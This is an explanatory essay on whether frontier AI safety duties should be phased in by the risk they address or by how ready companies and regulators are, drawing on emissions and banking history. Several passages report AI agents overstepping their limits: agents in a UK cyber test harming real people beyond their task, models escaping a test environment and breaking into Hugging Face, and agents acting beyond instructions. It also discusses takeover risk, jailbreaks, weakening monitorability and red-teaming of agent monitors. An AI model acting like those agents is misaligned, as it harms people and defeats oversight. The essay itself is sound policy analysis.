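# Sequencing AI safety requirements: by risk or by difficulty of implementation

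## What it means to put safety requirements in order

In regulation, sequencing means choosing the order in which legal duties take effect and the date of each. This matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a government can rarely bring all the safety duties it wants into force at once. Companies need time to hire and build, regulators need time to learn what to check, and some duties have no agreed test yet. There are two simple, competing rules for choosing the order. A risk-first order starts with the duties that should prevent the most harm, even if companies will struggle to meet them. A readiness-first order starts with the duties that companies can already meet and regulators can already check, and delays the rest until they can be met and checked too.

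Suppose a legislator wants to impose five duties on frontier developers. Each company would have to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. It would also have to report serious incidents to a public authority, let outsiders evaluate each model before release, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Finally, it would have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release in a given setting.

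### Harm prevented and difficulty

Each safety requirement can be placed on two axes, one for how much harm it would prevent and one for how hard it is to meet and to check. A rough first placement follows.

| Duty | Harm prevented | Difficulty | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low on its own | Low | Harm prevented |
| Report incidents | Moderate, mostly indirect | Low to moderate | Harm prevented |
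| Outside evaluation before release | Moderate to high | Moderate to very high | Both |
| Protect the weights | High | High | Mostly difficulty |
| Write a safety case | High if sound, possibly negative if not | Very high | Both |

The order of safety requirements matters because the most protective ones are, roughly, also the hardest to implement, although where several of them rank is open to challenge.

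The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, lists safety frameworks from twelve developers, so a duty to publish them would add little work for the large companies. It is less clear how much these frameworks improve safety. The same review notes that no standardised outside audits of compliance exist, and that companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's framework 10% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks, because the company states a preference for high-risk areas without setting out the scenarios behind it. A company could therefore meet a duty to publish with a poor framework. Defenders can reply that even a weak framework gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to.

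Incident reporting has a similar problem on the harm axis. A report arrives after something has gone wrong, so its value lies mostly in what regulators and other developers learn from it, which could be a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the lack of incident reporting as one reason nobody can say how well current safety practices work. The reports also need a common form. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing incident databases rely on volunteers and do not work together.

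Outside evaluation is the hardest requirement to place, because the phrase covers very different things. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found testing and auditing in 12 of the 13 documents it surveyed, more than any other kind of measure, but warned that frequent mention does not show importance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Most evaluators today get the same access as an ordinary user, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks. The version of this requirement that companies could meet next year is therefore also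 the one that would catch the least, and a statute that says only "outside evaluation" leaves open both how hard the requirement is to meet and how much risk it addresses.

Few people doubt that securing model weights matters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. When Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the California and New York frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice, information security was the only one of their four risk categories that all three covered in full. People disagree about how much security is needed. Stopping a foreign intelligence service is a different task from stopping a careless employee, and a theft does less harm if another developer has already released an equally capable model for anyone to download.

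Much of the appeal of safety cases is that they are common in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for frontier AI as nascent. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems, and a safety case cannot rule out a risk that its writers have not thought of. If a safety case persuades a board or a regulator to approve a release that they would otherwise have delayed, the duty to produce one does net harm.

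### Three kinds of capacity

"Difficulty" runs together three separate shortages: the company's, the regulator's, and a shortage of things that no single company or regulator owns.

Company capacity means staff, money and engineering, and protecting model weights depends mainly on it. A firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can usually afford more security engineers. Firms often hold back because of competition, since one that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A law that binds every rival on the same day reduces that risk.

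A duty that is easy for a company to meet can still be hard for a regulator to administer. Filing an incident report takes an afternoon, but the regulator needs people who can read a thousand reports and notice a pattern. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that even with those specialists they struggle to keep up with new models.

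Outside evaluation and safety cases both depend on a shared stock of tests, standards and auditors, and a company cannot fill gaps in it just by spending money. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists secure infrastructure that would let auditors examine a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft as something researchers still need to develop. Ziosi and colleagues add that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous evaluations.

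In European law, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to prove it themselves. A late standard is therefore a practical reason to delay the law, as the EU found with its AI Act.

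Separating the three shows what a delay could achieve. Extra time helps a company that is busy hiring, but it won't produce a test that nobody is paying to develop. Ziosi and colleagues make a related distinction when they classify open problems by cause. They attribute the question of how much access evaluators need to a lack of scientific consensus, which research may resolve. They class the independence of evaluators as a failure of implementation, because the company often picks the assessor, pays for the work and sets its scope. A rule might change that arrangement, but waiting will not.

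### Tools for staggering duties

Legislators have five common tools for spreading duties over time, and they can combine them.

- With a later date, the duty is in the statute from the start but binds only from a stated day.
- A phase-in raises the requirement in steps to its full strength, for example from one outside evaluation a year to one for every release.
- A size threshold limits the duty to developers or models above a stated size, often the computing power that went into training.
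- During a period without fines, the duty binds but the regulator cannot yet punish a breach.
- A trigger is a condition, such as a model reaching a stated capability, that brings the duty into force whatever the date.

Size thresholds are easy to apply but become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing power when it runs, which a threshold based on training does not count.

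Triggers have a voluntary precedent in the "if-then" commitments of AI companies' own frameworks. Under these, a developer adds security, deployment controls and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed such a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This shows that a trigger can tie safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than to a fixed date, but also that it works only as well as the test for those capabilities.

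Deadlines can also show which order someone has chosen. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes a timetable that six companies agreed on in December 2026 after signing a voluntary accord with the White House. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The earliest deadlines are for steps that a company can take alone and an outsider can easily confirm, so the timetable is a small example of readiness-first ordering. An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards.

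### Collingridge's dilemma

The choice of dates for safety requirements is part of an older problem of when to regulate a new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Control becomes harder because companies, workers and customers arrange their affairs around the technology and resist changes to it. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments began to regulate their emissions.

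AI makes the problem harder because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Developers face a version of it in their own safety work, called the "evidence dilemma". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence may backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe. Its approach is to prepare for some risks now and defer others until researchers know more about the capabilities behind them.

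*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but weaker than in its starkest form. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and with nuclear power and aviation, where a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They did worse where the mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people reacted, and where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

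General-purpose AI fits that last description well, but the dilemma does not affect all five duties equally. Theft of digital files is familiar, and regulators don't need a theory of advanced AI to see why a company should prevent it. Delaying that duty is also unusually harmful, because nobody can recall model weights once copies have spread. The knowledge half of the dilemma applies fully to a safety case for a model that might behave in ways nobody has seen before. Incident reports and published frameworks ease that half a little, since they produce some of the missing evidence.

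Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless. Genus and Stirling stress the less-quoted part of his work, in which he advised decision-makers to keep options open and to prefer choices they can correct cheaply. This gives legislators a reason to prefer duties that a regulator can later tighten, loosen or drop without much waste.

### Why bank rules serve as evidence

AI laws are too recent to show which order works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how the new requirements affect risk. Bank capital rules have a much longer record.

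A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its main component is common equity, the value of what the bank owns minus what it owes. The capital ratio is capital divided by the bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk. In an example from *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), a home loan of 100 Swiss francs with a risk weight of 30% counts as 30 francs of risk-weighted assets. If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank needs at least 2.40 francs of capital against the loan. If it holds 3 francs, its ratio on the loan is 10%. A riskier loan of the same size, with a weight of 100%, would need at least 8 francs.

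The international minimum comes from the Basel Committee. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, caused damage across borders. Its members are now 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. They agree on standards, but a standard binds a bank only once the bank's own jurisdiction has written it into its rules.

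Bank supervisors agreed on the Basel rules jointly, phased them in over years (the first part of Basel III, for instance, from 2013 to 2019) and applied them at different times in different places. Researchers can therefore compare banks that became subject to the same rule on different dates, and look at what banks did before the rules took full effect.

The comparison is limited because a regulator can raise a capital ratio by half a point a year, whereas a half-finished safety case may be of little use. Bank supervisors also know a good deal about the harm they want to prevent. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970, and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a high-income economy cost about 35% of annual output over three years. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI, so a legislator ranking the five duties by harm prevented has to rely largely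 on judgement.

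## The case for starting with the requirements that reduce the most risk

Defenders of a risk-first order do not deny that the most protective duties are hard to meet, but they argue that if nobody can yet show that a powerful model is safe, the government should hold back the model rather than the rule. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, took this position in November 2026, when she and two Democrats outlined the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill on frontier AI. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Jacobs, a Democrat from California, added that the AI industry, like any other, should not police itself.

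Much of the urgency comes from people who expect the danger soon. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

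### Harm that nobody can undo

Each year that a useful rule is delayed, the harm it would have prevented continues. Some harm also keeps building after its cause has stopped. Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the date of a ban affects how much damage they do long afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that stronger ozone policies adopted up to 1997 will prevent more than 22 million additional cataract cases among Americans born between 1985 and 2100.

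Irreversible harm is worse still, because it destroys the value of later rules. Christiano argues for fixing security first on these grounds. He expects that developers may at some point see a very powerful model going wrong and want to slow down. If their security is weak, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, there is a good chance that someone will steal the model, or the techniques for building it, during the delay. The thief could then race ahead, and slowing down would no longer make anyone safer. Other safety requirements therefore depend on security. For example, a government's power to halt a dangerous model does little once a copy is running beyond its reach.

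The argument also holds at much lower risk estimates than Christiano's. He puts the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and he concedes that few people share his view of what developers should do about it. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller can still want early security rules if a mistaken rule is easier to undo than a theft. It usually is, because a legislature can repeal a security standard, and the only loss is the money companies spent on it. The reasoning is weaker for safety cases, because a bad safety case could help justify a dangerous release that might be irreversible.

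Timing is a problem for legislators who make this case. The SAFE AI Act would let the government order a halt in an emergency almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Christiano is right that there is meaningful risk within six to 12 months, most of the bill would come too late for the first part of the danger. Even a security requirement that took effect tomorrow might come too late, because he thinks the repairs would take at least months and possibly six to 12, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until the repairs are finished. Anyone who accepts his timetable has to ask for a slowdown as well as a different order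 of requirements.

Someone can also accept that some harm is irreversible and still prefer to adopt requirements in steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that companies often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. He calls this untenable for models that could do serious harm or be stolen. Yet his plan begins with companies telling the government about their large training runs and their security. Strict standards and advance approval would follow as models become more capable.

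### Rules that make companies build what they lack

A company has little reason to pay for protection that its rivals skip, so the capacity to provide it may not develop until the law requires it. Security at AI companies is some evidence for this. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts the protection of model weights into five levels. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In November 2026 Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently entered the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Attackers have better tools than they had in 2024, so this does not prove that security stood still, but the gap remained after two years and a great deal of investment.

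A "technology-forcing" rule sets a limit that no existing technology can meet and gives companies a deadline to invent technology that can. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970.

The first federal emission limits for American cars, which applied to 1968 models, followed California's, as *Automobile and American Life* (2019) recounts. In 1970 Congress started from the harm instead. It estimated how far emissions would have to fall for the air to be healthy, settled on 90%, and wrote that into law. Lawmakers knew the technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, a trade association of emission-control manufacturers. In an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record, Senator John Cooper justified the law's deadline by calling cars "the major factor of pollution".

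The timeline *Milestones*, from the EPA, gives the original limits and dates. The last column adds what happened.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 for most cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981 at a looser 1.0; 0.4 from 1994 |

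The dates slipped repeatedly. In 1973 carmakers told the EPA that the limits were technically out of reach, while environmentalists warned that they would keep stalling if they got more time. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, gave the industry one more year but imposed interim limits for 1975, as Time reported. Congress added another year in 1974. By 1975 fuel prices and a recession had changed the politics, and officials were weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the industry's finances. The industry produced 16% of national output, according to an article in the Congressional Record. The EPA allowed another year. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

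Companies nevertheless built the technology. To meet the interim limits, they fitted most 1975 models with a catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Cars with "three-way" converters, which treat all three pollutants, met the amended limits from the 1981 model year. That was five years after the original deadline for nitrogen oxides and six years after the deadline for the other two pollutants.

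Those who prefer to wait for readiness can argue that the 1975 deadline was never realistic, and that a law with a deadline of 1981 would have avoided the disputes. Those who prefer to start with risk can reply that carmakers fitted converters within five years of a law whose limits they had called unfeasible, and that they did so because a limit was coming anyway. The history seems to favor the second argument on how fast companies innovate, and the first on whether the government can hold them to a date, though we can't know what would have happened under a later deadline. The federal Act also doesn't deserve all the credit. Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026), which puts today's cars at 99% cleaner than those of 1970, also credits California, which used its power to set stricter limits than the federal ones.

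The same statute offers a rough comparison between carmakers and fixed sources of pollution, such as power plants. Fixed sources could use off-the-shelf equipment, whereas carmakers without the right technology had to "go out and invent it", as Hagerty paraphrases Tom Cackette, a former California regulator. Yet scrubbers and selective catalytic reduction, which power plants use, are among the technologies that the EPA describes as unknown in 1970 and common today. New equipment spread there too, under rules that required less invention, so forcing is probably not the only cause of new technology. The EPA also finds that some of its air programmes cost less than forecasters expected, partly because they could not predict new technology. The phase-out of the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals finished four to six years early and cost 30% less than predicted. Judging a duty's difficulty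 by today's methods may therefore overstate it.

Conditions in the car industry were unusually good for forcing companies to adopt new technology. The emissions limit was a number, and the EPA could check it at the design stage, at the factory and on the road. Chemists already understood the basics of the catalytic converter, which the engineer Eugene Houdry had patented in the 1950s. Even so, carmakers could not have met the limit alone. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA had to make large filling stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

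Of the five duties in the running example, protecting model weights is most like the car emissions case, because the defences are known and a regulator can test them by hiring people to try to break in. A duty to write a sound safety case has no measurable standard like a grams-per-mile limit, and researchers have no existing invention to develop, like Houdry's patented catalytic converter. A deadline can speed up engineering more reliably than it can produce a scientific result. If a whole industry misses the deadline, the government must either stop the product or move the date, and in the 1970s it moved the date every time.

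### Whether waiting makes the task easier

Starting with the requirements that are ready to implement relies on tests, auditors and regulators catching up while the others are delayed. For some of the work, they may be falling behind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. In May 2026 its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how people oversee AI systems and how that oversight could weaken. AISI researchers have since tracked the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model. For example, models often write out their reasoning as they work, so a monitor, commonly another AI model, can read it. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".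 A check that works on today's models may therefore work less well on next year's, even if the people who run it get better at it.

Progress in capabilities has also "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), and some risks now appear during development, before any release. The institute draws a milder conclusion than the risk-first camp. It says it does not seek to mandate requirements and wants to work with companies on good practice that could later become formal standards.

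Some protections have improved quickly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of roughly 40 times. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system in some way. Those safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing a model. Taylor and colleagues studied a different problem, whether people can tell what a model is doing, and that is getting harder. So whether waiting helps depends on the duty. Filters against misuse may be easier to require next year, but oversight may be harder to recover once models have lost the properties that made it possible. That is a reason for an early duty to measure and preserve those properties, even while methods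 for using them are crude.

Companies can also pull back from voluntary checks. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the institute test new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute continued to test frontier models before release, as its December results show, but it does so with the companies' consent. A regulator that plans to learn from such tests until it is ready for a binding law therefore cannot count on them continuing.

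### Industries that grow able to resist

If the government delays, it may also lose its chance to act, because people come to depend on a technology, as Collingridge pointed out, and a larger industry has more to spend on lobbying. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, sponsors the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he writes that Congress did nothing about social media and left technology companies to regulate themselves, and that with AI "we can't wait".

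A company can resist strong regulation by supporting a weak law that leaves less room for a strong one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes that charge about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, arguing that the bill could close off stronger regulation just when politicians are most open to it.

American politics moved the other way in 2026. In June, a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Congress had three proposals, including a revised one from Trahan, that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.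 The industry was richer in December than in June, but over the summer the public had seen incidents in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions. Resistance seems to depend at least as much on how recently something has gone visibly wrong as on the size of the industry.

Car regulation suggests a narrower version of the argument. Congress passed the 1970 Clean Air Act when public concern was strong. When the economy later weakened, carmakers won delays and a looser limit, but they were bargaining over a requirement that already existed, and most of it survived. The Act also gave the makers of emission controls a commercial interest in strict limits. This is a good reason to put a demanding requirement into law early, but a weaker reason to make it take effect early, since Congress could set its content now and have it take effect later.

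### Compliance on paper

Critics of the risk-first order mainly object that companies will comply only on paper with duties that nobody can check. A developer could choose a friendly assessor and file a polished report that an understaffed regulator would accept. They argue that a hard duty imposed too soon is worse than none, because the public would wrongly believe that somebody had dealt with the risk, and the pressure for real work would fall.

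Campaigners for strict rules share part of this worry. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They want audits to be mandatory and independent of the companies. Independent audits would address the problem of friendly assessors, but they would not supply the missing tests.

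Defenders reply that an imperfect check still produces information, and that a binding duty gives that information consequences. In September 2015, for example, the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in nearly half a million American diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and cut emissions fully only while it ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For years, Volkswagen had complied only on paper with a rule that is among the easiest to measure. But university researchers found the gap by testing the cars on the road, and the legal limit made it an offence rather than just an awkward research result.

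Some AI laws already work on a similar principle. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), so a company that ignores even a weak framework breaks the law. The law also gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the state learns of some failures even if nobody predicted them.

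The UK institute's own testing shows that a flawed check can be informative but also dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute learned things about the models and its own weaknesses that it would not have learned by waiting for a perfect method. But it also exposed strangers to harm, and a law that made many less experienced assessors run such tests at once would multiply that danger.

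The reply therefore works best where a failed check leaves a trace that somebody else can find, as a theft or a broken promise usually does. A safety case that misses a danger may leave no trace until the harm occurs, and until then it falsely reassures the company and the regulator.

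## The case for waiting until companies and regulators are ready

People who favour waiting until companies and regulators are ready can accept that frontier AI is dangerous. They mainly fear introducing a duty that falsely reassures the public. Some of the arguments for their view are stronger than others.

### What an inspector would have to know

A law might forbid companies from releasing a frontier model until an outsider has evaluated it for dangerous capabilities. To enforce that law, a regulator has to decide who runs the test, what result counts as failing, how inaccurate the test can be, and what happens when a model fails.

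Outsiders can currently test only when the developer lets them. According to Brundage and colleagues, their access is often short and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes, however, that every level above the lowest on the four-level scale of audit assurance calls for deep access over months.

Outsiders have examined AI companies most closely through "embedded assessments", working inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another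 safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers had six days to work on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

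The access an auditor needs depends on the question, so a law that requires "full access" is not enough by itself. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's inner workings they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the inner workings when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing the inner workings was decisive for catching a developer who reported false answers. These tests mostly used small, purpose-built models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems.

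The regulator then needs a threshold for passing. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the regulator sets one limit for everyone: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier developers mostly set their own thresholds, based on a model's abilities rather than the probability of harm. At some companies, crossing a threshold means no release, while at others it means stronger safeguards. Many also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. A company that compares itself only with its rivals could pass every time while the risk from the whole industry rose.

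Even an agreed threshold is useless if the test cannot show whether a model exceeds it. METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-developed measures of general ability. METR estimates how long software tasks take human experts, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

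The interval was so wide because the model had solved nearly every task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimated that there were perhaps a dozen tasks the best models could not do reliably. A test with so few unsolved tasks can still show what a model can do, but not what it can't, and a rule about release depends on knowing what a model can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

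Longer tasks would not remove every error. METR's estimates depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 12-hour estimate could then mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The estimated rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the measure can show how fast models improve, but it is a poor basis for judging a single model. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported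 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Finally, failing a test must have a consequence. Under ordinary risk management, a company fixes the problem and tests again, and it holds back or recalls a product that still fails. The voluntary White House accord cannot impose a legal consequence, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. Its six signatories have set January dates for board reviews, according to Stan, so a bad finding may reach the directors, but no law obliges them to act on it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and then to the government if the company's own procedures fail. If a government blocked a release because of a test like METR's,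 it could expect the company to challenge the decision in court, citing the test's confidence interval.

All this is a good argument against requiring companies to pass evaluations today. It is a weaker argument against requiring them to give evaluators access, because an inspector can check whether they did so without any theory of dangerous capabilities. Security requirements fall somewhere in between, because a successful break-in proves that a company's defences have a hole, but a failed one does not prove that they meet a given standard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with the many existing AI security standards.

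### Immature methods written into law

The second argument for waiting is that settling these questions in law, by naming the test, the threshold and the permitted error, would lock in the methods available when the law passed. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and within a year its tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. A statute that named those tasks would have become outdated just as quickly.

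Setting the deadline for outside testing at release may be a mistake. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before launch, but Charnock and colleagues argue that the risks also depend on how developers use models internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so the company could have obeyed a pre-release law without any outsider examining the controls that failed. California did not require OpenAI to report the breach either. Goyal and colleagues explain that the state requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

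Legislators can avoid lock-in by writing loosely. The EU's code of practice calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", and the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. Such wording will not go out of date quickly, but it gives an inspector little to measure. Two reasons for waiting therefore conflict, because a more exact duty is easier to enforce but becomes obsolete sooner. Waiting helps with both only if test methods settle, and for frontier models they have not. A law that lets a regulator choose the method and revise it each year may deal with lock-in better than delay.

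### Broken deadlines and fixed costs

Readiness-first supporters also worry that companies will take deadlines less seriously if the government does not enforce them. Suppose a security programme costs $10 million, the fine for not having one is $40 million, and the regulator catches half of all offenders. A company that is 90% sure the deadline will hold should expect to lose $18 million by ignoring the requirement, so it pays for the programme. If it is only 40% sure, the expected loss is $8 million, and it waits. Once most companies reason this way, most are unprepared at the deadline, and the government has to postpone it. The companies that did prepare have spent money that their rivals saved, and will be slower to prepare next time.

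This is an argument about incentives, not a finding about how AI companies have behaved. It fits some known cases, such as the EU's postponement of its AI Act's high-risk duties after standards bodies missed their deadlines. But American carmakers fitted catalytic converters even though every deadline moved, because interim limits applied. A readiness-first schedule can also lose credibility, because companies have little reason to prepare if the date moves whenever they are not ready.

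Expensive safety requirements could leave the market to the companies that are already largest. A $5 million evaluation takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. This matters less for frontier duties, since few small companies train such models and a law can exempt them, as the Illinois audit duty does by covering only large developers. Small companies would suffer more from a shortage of evaluators. If twenty developers needed an audit by the same date and only a handful of organisations could do the work, the richest developers would book them first. A delay could ease the shortage and also lower the price of evaluations. For example, it could allow time to introduce the standard contracts that Charnock and colleagues suggest, so that each developer and evaluator need not draft an agreement from scratch.

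### What waiting is worth

The most general argument is that waiting has option value, because a government that decides later can use what it has learned in the meantime. A made-up example shows when this outweighs the harm from delay. Suppose a duty costs $100 million to set up and there is a 50% chance that its method works. If it works, it prevents $40 million of harm in the first year and $200 million after that. If it doesn't, it prevents nothing and the set-up money is lost.

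If the government imposes the duty now, the expected gain is half of $240 million, less the $100 million set-up cost, or $20 million. If it waits a year and research shows during that year whether the method works, the $100 million is spent only if it does. The expected gain is then half of the $100 million difference between $200 million and the set-up cost, or $50 million. In general, if *p* is the chance that the method works, *C* is the set-up cost and *B* is the harm that a working duty would prevent during the delay, waiting is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is greater than *p* × *B*.

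The formula can also support acting now. In the example, acting now becomes better once the harm prevented in the first year exceeds $100 million, and a stolen model or an AI system beyond anyone's control could cost far more. The calculation also assumes that research will show whether the method works even if the duty is not in force. If only real compliance can show that, the government will face the same uncertainty a year later, after a year of preventable harm.

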